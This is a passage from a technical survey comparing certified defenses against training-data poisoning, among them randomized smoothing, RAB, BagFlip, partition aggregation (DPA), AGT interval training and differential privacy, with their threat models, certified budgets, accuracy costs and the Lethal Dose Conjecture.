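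On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing certified half the test images against 175 label flips. Levine and Feizi raised this to 392 with the label-only version of DPA. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy at distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, to 94.5% compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

This classifier can also be certified without smoothing. Because the score is linear in the labels, one could flip the most influential labels first and count how many flips move the score across one half. With the features and training settings fixed, this gives the exact budget for the classifier without noise.

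### Adding noise to the training inputs

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of every training input. Let $d_i$ be the Euclidean length of the attacker's shift to the features of example $i$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two leading classes. The prediction holds whenever

$$\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma\,(z_A - z_B)}{2}.$$

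Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the values that a standard normal variable stays below with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The budget limits the total distance over the whole training set, not the number of examples changed. If the attacker adds the same pattern to $r$ examples, the largest permitted pattern has a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$.

The number of models also limits this budget. If 1,000 models agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.993, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the total distance can be at most 1.23. This allows a pattern of length 0.1 on up to 151 images, or one of length 1 on a single image. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a pattern of length 0.1 can appear on at most 24 images. In a grey image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a pattern of length 0.1 could change one pixel by a tenth of its range, and a pattern of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white.

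RAB bounds changes to features only. The certificate compares the model with one trained on unaltered inputs but with the same labels, so it doesn't protect against labels the attacker has flipped.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Weber and colleagues tested patterns of length 0.1 on networks they had pretrained and then fine-tuned on a small part of each dataset. They report certified accuracy only for test inputs on which the attack succeeded against ordinary training.

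| Dataset | Base models | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 93% | 93% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59–61% | 57% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93–95% | 92% | 9–16% |

These figures depend on a correction at test time. A network trained only on noisy images does badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues add a fixed noise pattern to each model's test inputs. They generate the pattern from a hash of the trained model file, so it counts as part of the model and the proof still holds. The correction raised certified accuracy at small distances on ImageNette from about 20% to about 80%.

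For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority label of the most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues compute the smoothed probabilities directly, so the result has no sampling error. They round distances to 200 levels, which lets them add up the probability of every possible combination of labels among the nearest three examples. Certifying one input takes about 2.5 seconds. On a dataset of spam emails, they certified 33% to 42% of the inputs on which the attack had worked, but on images they certified less than 2%.

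*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also tested noise without sampling and concluded that it had limited effectiveness. Both methods keep every poisoned example in every training set, so the noise has to mask the effect of all of them at once.

### Combining samples with noise

BagFlip trains each base model on a random sample of the training set, which reduces the number of poisoned examples, and adds noise to that sample. Every feature keeps its value with probability $\rho$ and otherwise changes to another. The certificate for plain bagging counts no vote from a sample that contains a poisoned example. In BagFlip, noise may turn the poisoned example and its clean original into the same training example, so the certificate can still count part of the sample's vote.

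To use this, Zhang and colleagues need a sharper tool than total variation distance. They rank the possible random datasets by how much more likely they are under clean data than under poisoned data. The worst base model predicts the right class on the datasets at the top of this ranking, which poisoning makes rarer. In one of their examples, four outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | From clean data | From poisoned data |
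|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a base model predicts the right class with probability 0.95 on clean data. In the worst case, it is right on outcomes 1, 2 and 3, which have a total clean probability of 0.9, and on half of outcome 4. Its probability of being right under poisoned data is then $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8$. The total variation distance is 0.3, so the simpler argument would guarantee only $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$. The ranking comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jia and colleagues and Weber and colleagues also use.

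BagFlip can sample far too many datasets to rank one by one. Zhang and colleagues group those with the same ratio of probabilities and ignore samples that contain unusually many poisoned examples. This makes the guarantee slightly weaker but cuts preparation time for MNIST from 85 hours to two. Training 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

The benefit depends on how much the attacker can alter each example. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, with samples of 100 and each pixel kept with probability 0.8, against an attacker who can change one pixel per poisoned image.

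| Training images poisoned | Bagging | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 24.2% |

If the attacker may change eight or more pixels per image, bagging does better, because the noise then costs accuracy without hiding the changes.

BagFlip works with features that take a limited set of values. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* extends the combination to continuous noise and reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, and of bagging against replacement, as special cases. Suppose the attacker shifts each of $r$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean length, and the developer adds Gaussian noise to the samples. The framework then bounds the total variation distance by

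$$\delta = \sum_{s=0}^{m} P(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a sample contains $s$ poisoned examples and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise, the bracket is 1 for every $s$ above zero, which gives back the formula for bagging. In the earlier example with 100 poisoned examples, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and shifts of at most $\epsilon = 1$ lower $\delta$ from 0.154 to 0.107. The required gap falls from 0.31 to 0.21. The framework can also use other distance measures, which give tighter results.

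In the MNIST experiments, with up to 10,000 base models, this advantage over bagging was large at $\epsilon = 1$ and almost gone at $\epsilon = 2$. Random label flips improved on bagging only in tasks with two classes. An image stays recognizable when noise changes each pixel slightly, but only the label gives the correct class, so flipping it does more damage. In the task of distinguishing ones from sevens, strong noise on both inputs and labels gave some certificates with up to 3.5% of the training data poisoned. The best balance between sampling and noise remains an open question.

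### Certificates from differential privacy

Some training procedures already contain enough randomness for a certificate. Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data can barely affect the outcome of training. Papers usually write its two parameters as $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, but these letters are taken, so call them $\lambda$ and $\tau$. A training procedure $M$ is private if, for any two datasets that differ in one unit and any set $E$ of possible models,

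$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\lambda} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \tau.$$

The unit can be one example or everything one user contributes. Smaller values of $\lambda$ mean stronger privacy.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this into a poisoning certificate. In federated learning, many users train a shared model by sending updates from their own data to a server. The server limits the size of each update and adds noise. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the expected confidence of the resulting model in its two leading classes. One malicious user can reduce $p_A$ to no less than $e^{-\lambda}(p_A - \tau)$ and raise $p_B$ to no more than $e^{\lambda} p_B + \tau$. Applying the privacy guarantee once for each additional user shows that the prediction holds against any number of malicious users below

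$$K = \frac{1}{2\lambda} \ln \frac{p_A(e^{\lambda} - 1) + \tau}{p_B(e^{\lambda} - 1) + \tau}.$$

In an experiment with 200 users on distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, the best setting was $\lambda \approx 0.63$ with $\tau = 0.0029$. Even complete confidence, with $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$, gives $K \approx 4.5$, so the method can certify robustness to at most four malicious users. Xie and colleagues reached about four, with 97% clean accuracy. Stronger privacy would raise $K$ if $p_A$ and $p_B$ stayed the same, but it needs more noise, which brings them closer together. Beyond a certain point, increasing privacy reduces the number of certified predictions.

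The certificate holds even if malicious users send arbitrary updates rather than just poisoned data, as long as the server follows the protocol. When counting individual poisoned examples, it has been much weaker than bagging. In classifying ones and sevens, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned examples, while an earlier privacy-based bound on average accuracy had already fallen to zero. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* cites a 2026 method by Saxena and colleagues that aims for a tighter conversion by using the full trade-off between $\lambda$ and $\tau$ instead of a single pair.

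Estimating the expected confidences again takes many models, and Xie and colleagues averaged over 1,000 to compute their certified accuracies. Each model is trained on the private data, so by standard accounting the total $\lambda$ for 1,000 models is 1,000 times that of one. The poisoning certificate still holds because it depends only on the privacy of a single training run, but the users' privacy guarantee becomes practically meaningless.

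## Do the certified budgets count the same attacks?

Suppose an attacker deletes 30 training examples and inserts 70 new ones. Under DPA this is 100 changes, because Levine and Feizi count every example that appears in only one of the two datasets. Under bagging it is 70, because Jia and colleagues count the fewest modifications, deletions and insertions that turn one dataset into the other, and 30 of the insertions pair up with the deletions as modifications. It is also 70 under AGT's substitution rule, which covers an attacker who removes up to $n$ examples and adds up to $n$ arbitrary ones. The three counts agree if the attacker only inserts examples. They differ most if the attacker only replaces examples, because each replacement counts as two changes under DPA and one under the other methods.

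On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, DPA certifies half the test images as correct against any attack that changes at most 509 partitions. This covers 509 insertions or deletions, since each changes one partition. It also covers 509 label flips, because the pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a relabeled image stays in its partition and affects one vote. It covers only 254 replacements, because the new image may fall in a different partition from the old one, so each replacement can change two.

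### Changes per batch and changes in total

AGT applies its budget to each batch separately. At every step, its bounds on the average gradient allow for $n$ tampered examples. This is sound because an attacker who changes $n$ examples in the whole dataset can't have changed more than $n$ in any one batch. The bounds also cover stronger attackers who change $n$ examples in every batch.

Suppose 60,000 examples form 60 batches of 1,000, and AGT certifies a prediction with $n = 10$. The certificate covers 600 changed examples if each batch contains ten of them, but it doesn't cover 11 changed examples in the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues therefore point out that a claim about the whole dataset holds only for $n$ changes in total. In their retinal-scan experiment, they tested attacks on up to 10% of each batch of 6,000. If the attacker can choose where the poison goes, this means 600 scans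 in total, however many batches there are.

The exception is a budget as large as the batch. The household-electricity model was trained on about two million records in batches of 10,000. With $n = 9{,}999$, a dataset-wide claim would cover 9,999 changed records, since 10,000 could all fall in one batch and exceed the budget. With $n = 10{,}000$, it covers changes to all two million records, because no batch can contain more than 10,000.

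A per-batch budget loosens AGT's bounds when batches are small. If the attacker may replace 100 examples and each batch holds 100 or fewer, AGT has to allow for the replacement of every example in every batch, so the bounds no longer depend on the clean data. The program in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this by enforcing the budget once over the whole dataset.

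Sosnin and colleagues also suggest a probabilistic alternative. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know the order of the data and that the poisoned examples are distributed uniformly at random across the batches. The developer can then calculate how many poisoned examples a batch is likely to contain and run AGT with that smaller number.

With 100 poisoned examples in 60 batches of 1,000, the average is 1.7 per batch, and the chance that any batch contains more than nine is at most about 0.04%. AGT could therefore use $n = 9$ instead of $n = 100$. If the developer reshuffles the data for each of five epochs, 300 batches could exceed the limit, and the chance that at least one does rises to about 0.2%. These figures don't hold if the attacker can influence the order of the data. For example, someone could upload 100 poisoned files in a row to a site whose files the developer reads in order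 of upload.

### One attack in each method's units

The table expresses one attack in each method's units. The attack replaces 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images with arbitrary ones. For the federated method of Xie and colleagues, the conversion assumes 200 users with 300 images each.

| Method | Size of the attack in its units | What this means for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 200 insertions and deletions | The winning class must lead by 400 votes, or 401 if it loses ties |
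| DPA for label flips | 100, if only the labels differ | The lead must be 200 votes, or 201; new images are outside the threat model |
| AGT, substitution | $n = 100$ | The bounds allow 100 replacements in every batch |
| AGT, limited changes | 100 examples, with $\epsilon$ covering the full range of each pixel | The bounds are probably too loose to use |
| Bagging | 100 modifications | With samples of 100, the two leading probabilities must differ by 0.31 |
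| Noise on training inputs | A total distance of up to 280 | With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 models, the limit was 1.23; new labels are outside the threat model |
| Differential privacy per user | Between 1 and 100 users | The certificate depends on who supplied the images |

The distance of 280 comes from the size of the images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ apart. For 100 images at that distance, the total is $28 \times \sqrt{100} = 280$. Real digits are closer together than this, but still much too far apart for noise alone to certify their replacement.

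Replacing one image can change two votes under DPA, because it can alter both the partition that held the old image and the one that receives the new image. Under bagging, it alters the samples that drew that image's position in the dataset. With 1,200 partitions, each DPA model trains on about 50 images, and 100 replacements can change 200 votes, so the winner needs a lead of a third of all votes. If bagging also uses samples of 50, the two leading probabilities need to differ by only 0.16.

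For label flips, partitioning and random selection need almost the same lead in votes to certify a prediction. Levine and Feizi compare their label-only method, with 50 labels per partition, to an ensemble whose members each keep 50 randomly chosen labels. Flipping 200 labels can affect at most 16.7% of the partitions, compared with 15.4% of the random selections.

### Several passes over the same poison

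Each poisoned example contributes one gradient per epoch. If the training set is divided into 60 batches and training lasts five epochs, the 100 replaced images contribute 500 poisoned gradients over 300 updates. With $n = 100$, AGT allows for 100 poisoned gradients in each update, or 30,000 in all. AGT therefore computes its bounds for 60 times as many poisoned gradients as the attack contributes.

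AGT's threat model also includes attackers who tamper with different examples in each epoch. Someone who controls a live source of data might be able to do this, but someone who altered a stored dataset before training can't. AGT's certificate covers both attackers, provided no batch contains more than $n$ tampered examples. The exact program assumes one poisoned dataset that stays the same throughout training.

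The number of epochs does not affect the budget of DPA or bagging. Both treat a base model's vote as lost if its training data contain any poison, whether the model trains on the poisoned example once or a hundred times. Under AGT, more epochs leave $n$ unchanged but widen the parameter interval.

The budgets count the same attacks in one experiment, where Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with the label-only version of DPA and with randomized smoothing on MNIST. AGT's training put all the images in a single batch, so $n$ flips per batch are also $n$ flips in the dataset. The other two methods also count each flipped label as one change. AGT still allows for different flips in each of the three epochs, which loosens its bounds but doesn't change which attacks the budget describes.

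### What the proofs hold fixed

AGT assumes that the order of the data, the starting weights and the hyperparameters don't depend on the attack. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. Developers often choose them by trying several values and keeping the best. If they do this with data that the attacker may have poisoned, the poison can affect their choice, and the certificate doesn't account for that. The same problem arises if they stop training when the error on a poisoned validation set begins to rise.

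DPA allows more tuning. It can tune each base model's settings on that model's own partition, because the proof already counts the vote of a poisoned partition as lost. Tuning on the whole training set would break the proof, since one poisoned example could then change the settings of every base model.

An AGT certificate applies to only one random seed, because it fixes the starting weights and the order. A developer who retrains with another seed has to compute new bounds. AGT could begin with an interval of possible starting weights, but interval arithmetic never narrows a weight's interval during training, so all the initial uncertainty would remain at the end. DPA fixes a seed for each partition. Bagging doesn't need fixed seeds, because its probabilities already average over the randomness in training.

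The assumption about order is easy to satisfy when the attacker alters or replaces examples, since each new example can take the old one's place in every batch. It is harder to satisfy when the attacker inserts or deletes examples. Suppose 12 examples form three batches of four in file order, and the attacker deletes the first example. The batches then contain examples 2–5, 6–9 and 10–12, so one deletion has changed all three.

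AGT's removal rule doesn't cover this shift, because it assumes the remaining examples stay in their batches. The substitution rule with $n = 1$ does cover it, since each batch has lost one example and gained at most one. This works only if the number of batches stays the same and the developer doesn't shuffle the data. Even with the same seed, shuffling 59,999 examples usually produces a completely different order from shuffling 60,000, so after one deletion most batches may have little in common with the original ones. A developer could prevent this by choosing each example's batch by a hash of the example.

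DPA already uses a hash in this way to choose partitions, so an insertion can change the training order in only one partition, and the proof already assumes that partition's vote is lost. Levine and Feizi note that reordering the training data also leaves DPA's prediction unchanged. AGT's certificate assumes that no such attack occurs.

### Small changes, arbitrary examples and numerical outputs

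Suppose a faulty or hostile camera makes every training image slightly brighter. This changes the contents of every partition, so DPA can't certify any prediction against it. The small size of the changes doesn't help, because DPA counts a barely visible change to an image the same way as the addition of a new one. In AGT, a smaller limit $\epsilon$ on the size of each change gives narrower gradient bounds.

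AGT can also use more specific knowledge about the attacker. If the attacker can only swap the labels of two classes, AGT needs to widen the gradient intervals only for those classes. In the retinal-scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could tamper only with scans of one disease, which made up half of each batch. DPA's vote count can't take into account which label swaps are possible.

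DPA has the advantage when the poisoned examples can be anything, because it covers them without the gradient clipping that AGT needs. The exact program limits the inputs instead of the gradients by assuming that every replacement comes from a bounded set. For images and many physical measurements, this set can include every possible input, so the assumption loses little generality.

The two approaches also give guarantees about different kinds of output. DPA, as Levine and Feizi define it, certifies the class that wins a vote. AGT bounds the model's outputs themselves, so it can also limit the error of a model that predicts a number. If poisoning can move the output anywhere between $\hat y^L$ and $\hat y^U$, and the true value is $y$, the squared error is at most

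$$\max\left\{(\hat y^L - y)^2,\; (\hat y^U - y)^2\right\}.$$

For example, suppose a model predicts a household's power use as 2.3 kilowatts, and AGT bounds the prediction under poisoning between 2.0 and 2.6. If the true value is 3.0, the squared error is at least 0.16 and at most 1.0. Averaging the upper bounds over a test set gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do to the model as a whole. Sosnin and colleagues used this method for a car's predicted steering angles, where the attacker could change each poisoned label by a small amount.

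With randomized smoothing, the choice of sampling or noise determines which attacks the certificate covers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* allows for combined attacks by setting four limits: how many training examples the attacker may alter, and how far each example's features, its label, and the test input may move. The framework then looks for all combinations of the four that a prediction can withstand, because a stricter limit on one allows a looser limit on another. With samples of 100 from 60,000 examples and noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a gap of 0.21 certifies 100 inputs shifted by up to 1, or about 180 shifted by up to 0.5. The framework doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

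### The threat models side by side

In the table, a guarantee is "certain" if it holds for the trained model with no allowance for sampling error. The probabilistic methods' guarantees hold only if the attacker chooses the poisoned data before the developer draws the random samples or noise.

| Method | What the attacker may do | Unit of budget | Main assumptions | Form of guarantee | Ordinary training unchanged? |
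|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Insert, delete or replace any examples | One insertion or deletion in the dataset; a replacement costs two | Each base model depends only on its own partition | Certain, for a predicted class | No, it trains one model per partition |
| DPA for label flips | Change labels | One flip in the dataset | The inputs are trustworthy | Certain, for a predicted class | No, it trains one model per partition |
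| AGT, limited changes | Move features by up to $\epsilon$ and labels by up to $\nu$ | One example, with $n$ allowed in every batch | Fixed order, starting weights and hyperparameters | Certain, for a class or a numerical error | Yes |
| AGT, removal | Delete examples | One deletion, with $n$ allowed in every batch | As above, and other examples keep their batches | Certain, for a class or a numerical error | Yes |
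| AGT, substitution | Replace examples with anything | One replacement, with $n$ allowed in every batch | Fixed order, starting weights and hyperparameters | Certain, for a class or a numerical error | No, it clips gradients |
| Exact program | Make limited changes, or replace examples from a bounded set | One example in the dataset | Fixed order, starting weights and hyperparameters | Certain and complete | Yes, but only for very small models |
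| Bagging | Modify, insert or delete any examples | One change of any kind in the dataset | Random samples of the data | Holds with a chosen confidence | No, it trains many models on samples |
| Noise on training inputs | Shift features | Total distance over the dataset | The labels are unaltered | Usually holds with a chosen confidence | No, it trains many models on noisy data |
| Sampling combined with noise | Alter examples within set limits | One example, with limits on each change | No insertions or deletions | Holds with a chosen confidence | No, it trains many models on noisy samples |
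| Differential privacy per user | Send any updates | One user | The server follows the protocol | Holds with a chosen confidence | No, it limits updates and adds noise |

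## Which method certifies more, and what does it cost in accuracy and computation?

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with the label-only version of DPA and with randomized smoothing on MNIST, for an attacker who can only flip labels. DPA certified more than AGT at every budget they tested, but DPA took hours to train and AGT took seconds. AGT certified more than smoothing only when the attacker could flip few labels.

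They ran AGT and copied the DPA and smoothing curves from the original papers. For the DPA curve, Levine and Feizi report that an ensemble with 3,000 partitions classifies 93.9% of test images correctly without an attack and still has a certified accuracy of 50% at 645 flips. They put smoothing's clean accuracy below 60%, and at 200 flips smoothing certifies fewer than half of the images as correct. AGT could therefore beat smoothing at small budgets without especially tight bounds.

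The three methods also used different models and features. AGT certified a linear classifier on images compressed to 32 numbers, while DPA's base models used features from a network trained to recognize rotations. Sosnin and colleagues point out that each DPA base model was larger than AGT's classifier and trained under fewer restrictions. The comparison therefore can't separate the strength of the certificates from the quality of the models. However, a larger model or longer training would have loosened AGT's bounds, so AGT might well have certified less.

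Sosnin and colleagues estimate that DPA takes about 20 hours, at 0.4 minutes for each of 3,000 models. Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model on one graphics processor for the label-only version, which comes to eight hours, plus the time to train the shared feature network once. The models don't depend on each other, so 100 processors could train them in about five minutes. AGT needed three updates of 1.6 seconds each to certify a single budget. Certifying 100 different budgets would take about eight minutes, a sixtieth of DPA's eight hours.

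### What DPA certified in 2020

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image datasets. In the table, the median budget is the one at which certified accuracy is 50%. Misclassified images count as uncertified, so the median depends on clean accuracy as well as on vote margins.

| Dataset and attack | Partitions | Median budget | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
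| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs, insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| MNIST, label flips | 1,200 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
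| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| Traffic signs, label flips | 50 | 25 | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

The best median certificates against insertions and deletions cover 0.85% of the training set on MNIST, 0.05% on traffic signs and 0.02% on CIFAR-10. MNIST is unusual in that voting works well even with weak base models. With 3,000 partitions, each base model trains on about 20 images and classifies only half of the test images correctly. Its mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes.

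An ensemble of $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ changes, so a large certificate requires many partitions. But each additional partition leaves less data for each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions raised the maximum possible certificate from 25 changes to 125 but lowered the median certificate from nine to five. The larger ensemble classified only 55.7% of images correctly, so certified accuracy fell to half once a few percent of those images had vote margins too narrow to certify.

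Label flips behave differently because the base models share features learned from trusted images. On CIFAR-10, base models trained with 50 labels per partition reached 75.8% accuracy. With only 50 partitions, the median budget reached the ceiling of 25, so the number of partitions limited the budget, rather than the quality of the models.

### More recent figures

On CIFAR-10, boosted DPA with a run-off tolerates 20 inserted or deleted training samples at a certified accuracy close to 50%, up from nine in 2020.

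Some of the largest budgets against label flips now come from a single model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* treats a very wide network as a kernel machine. With strong enough regularization, the network's score for a class is a sum over the training examples with that label, each weighted by its similarity to the test image. Flipping a label moves an example from one sum to another but does not change the weights. With two classes, flipping the most influential labels first therefore gives the exact budget, as it does for the linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues without noise. The paper extends the method to several classes.

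On CIFAR-10, this method still certified some images at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while DPA with 1,000 partitions can't certify any beyond 500 flips. This method also certified considerably more than AGT. When distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, a single model kept a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble of such models had zero.

Like the earlier kernel certificates, these assume infinite width. The possible error for a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ neurons shrinks in proportion to $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, so widening the network from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons cuts this error by a little more than half. Exact analysis also does not always give a larger budget. A ten-partition ensemble in the paper had a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, well below DPA's 392, even though the paper takes its median over correctly classified images only,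 which tends to raise it.

Pretrained models also change the comparison, because they need very little new data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models (2025)* certifies the adaptation of such a model to a new task with a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark for learning from few examples, its method had a certified accuracy of 96% with three poisoned examples, compared with about 60% for DPA. DPA splits the few examples into partitions, which leaves almost none for each of its models. The paper's certificate covers the examples used for adaptation but not the data used to pretrain the model.

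### DPA with a thousand classes

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on a much harder task, classifying ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

Wang and Feizi also made the base models smaller. Earlier work gave every partition the same network one would train on the full dataset, so a prediction from $k$ models took $k$ times the computation of a prediction from one. Most of the computation in a neural network grows with the square of its width, since each neuron in a layer connects to each neuron in the next, so they divided the width by $\sqrt{k}$. Each model then needs about $1/k$ of the computation per image, and all $k$ together need about as much as one full-width model.

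Training should need even less computation, because each narrow model also sees only $1/k$ of the images. In theory, 16 partitions would cut the baseline's 5.3 hours of training to 20 minutes, but the measured time was 2.9 hours. In narrow networks, other parts of the computation take most of the time, such as the final layer with its 1,000 outputs, where computation shrinks only in proportion to the width.

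The table gives their results on one graphics processor. Inference time covers all 50,000 validation images, processed in batches of 512. Top-100 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the 100 classes with the most support. The last column follows from the ceiling of $k/2$.

| Partitions | Training, hours | Inference, seconds | Accuracy | Top-100 accuracy | Most changes any certificate could cover |
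|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 5.3 | 13.6 | 52.5% | 97.0% | – |
| 3 | 3.7 | 26.6 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 29.9 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 44.7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 56.0 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 |

With 16 partitions, inference took nearly six times as long as with one model, and eight times as long in batches of 128. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Using 16 partitions reduced the number of correct answers by about two-thirds, and the resulting certificates can cover at most eight changes among 1.28 million images.

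Most of this loss came from dividing the data, and little of it from using narrower networks. An ordinary model with half the baseline's width, trained on all the images, reached 50.7%, while four DPA models of that same width reached only 32.1%.

Wang and Feizi propose a rule for choosing the number of partitions. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $n$ the number that a single model needs to come close to the desired accuracy. They call $N/n$ the data-to-complexity ratio and use it to estimate the largest number of partitions that preserves accuracy. For example, if a developer has 100,000 examples and a model needs 5,000, the ratio is 20, so DPA could use about 20 partitions and certify at most ten insertions or deletions. The developer can estimate $n$ by training single models on small fractions of the data, which takes much less computation than training several full ensembles.

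The rule assumes that an ensemble is not much more accurate than its members. On ImageNet, models trained on a sixteenth of the data were 10.9% accurate, and voting raised accuracy only to 18.3%. Wang and Feizi found that voting helped least where the ensemble was already accurate, as in the top-100 results with few partitions. The rule would be much too strict on MNIST, where voting raised accuracy from 49.5% to 93.4%.

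### A conjectured limit for every defense

The same ratio appears in a conjectured limit on all defenses. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defense can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$.

The formal version concerns one test input $x_0$ with most likely label $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. The conjecture holds that for every learner and every $N$, an attacker can turn the clean dataset $D$ into a poisoned one $D'$ such that

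$$\Pr[\text{the learner predicts } y_0 \text{ from } D'] \le \frac{1}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of changes}] \le c\,\frac{N}{n},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $c$ is a constant. The attacker thus reduces the learner to guessing at best. As in DPA, each insertion or deletion counts as one change. The attacker knows the distribution that the clean data come from.

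Intuitively, if one in every $n$ examples is poisoned, a random group of $n$ contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples to learn the task then has no reliably clean group of that size to train on.

Wang and colleagues prove the scaling in several simplified tasks. In one, the inputs already form $k$ recognizable clusters, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to each cluster, which takes a number of examples proportional to $k$. An attacker can swap the labels of two clusters by relabeling a share $2/k$ of the data, and a learner that relies on the labels will then swap them too. In another task, the learner must memorize the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. This takes a number of examples proportional to $m$, and poisoning a share of the data proportional to $1/m$ defeats any defense. Wang and colleagues also analyze classes whose inputs follow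 bell-shaped distributions around different centres.

A more general argument uses two possible data distributions, $U$ and $V$, for which the correct answers on $x_0$ differ. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart with fixed confidence. An attacker can make $N$ examples from $U$ look exactly like data from $V$ by altering an average of $\delta N$ of them. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $N = 50{,}000$, altering an average of 500 examples makes the two cases indistinguishable, so no learner can be right in both. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it in general, because telling two distributions apart can take many more than $1/\delta$ examples.

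If the conjecture is true, DPA is already as good as possible up to a constant factor. Suppose a developer gives each partition the $n$ examples that the best learner needs, which makes $N/n$ partitions. If the winning class leads by a share $g$ of the votes, DPA certifies about

$$\frac{g}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions or deletions. This grows with $N/n$ just as the conjectured limit does. With 50,000 examples, $n = 1{,}000$ and a lead of 40% of the votes, DPA certifies about ten changes.

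The conjecture doesn't specify the constant, so it gives no numerical ceiling for a dataset such as CIFAR-10. A new method could still double or triple DPA's budgets without contradicting it. The conjecture does imply that large gains must come from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the data augmentation, the random alterations, such as shifts and colour changes, applied to training images. With better augmentation, base models reached similar accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. Splitting the training data into more, smaller partitions then roughly doubled the certified budget on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

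Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had certified far larger budgets than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable. They compared images by hand-designed features that describe edge directions. When DPA's base models used the same features, DPA certified similar budgets. The advantage had come from a learner that needed less data, as the conjecture would predict.

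The label-flip results also fit this explanation. When the features could be trusted, DPA needed only 50 labels per model on CIFAR-10 instead of 1,000 images, so it could use 20 times as many partitions.

The conjecture deals with attacks on one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners? (2023)* argues that it may therefore overestimate the strength of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because those attacks must affect many test inputs with one poisoned dataset.

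### When the output is a steering angle

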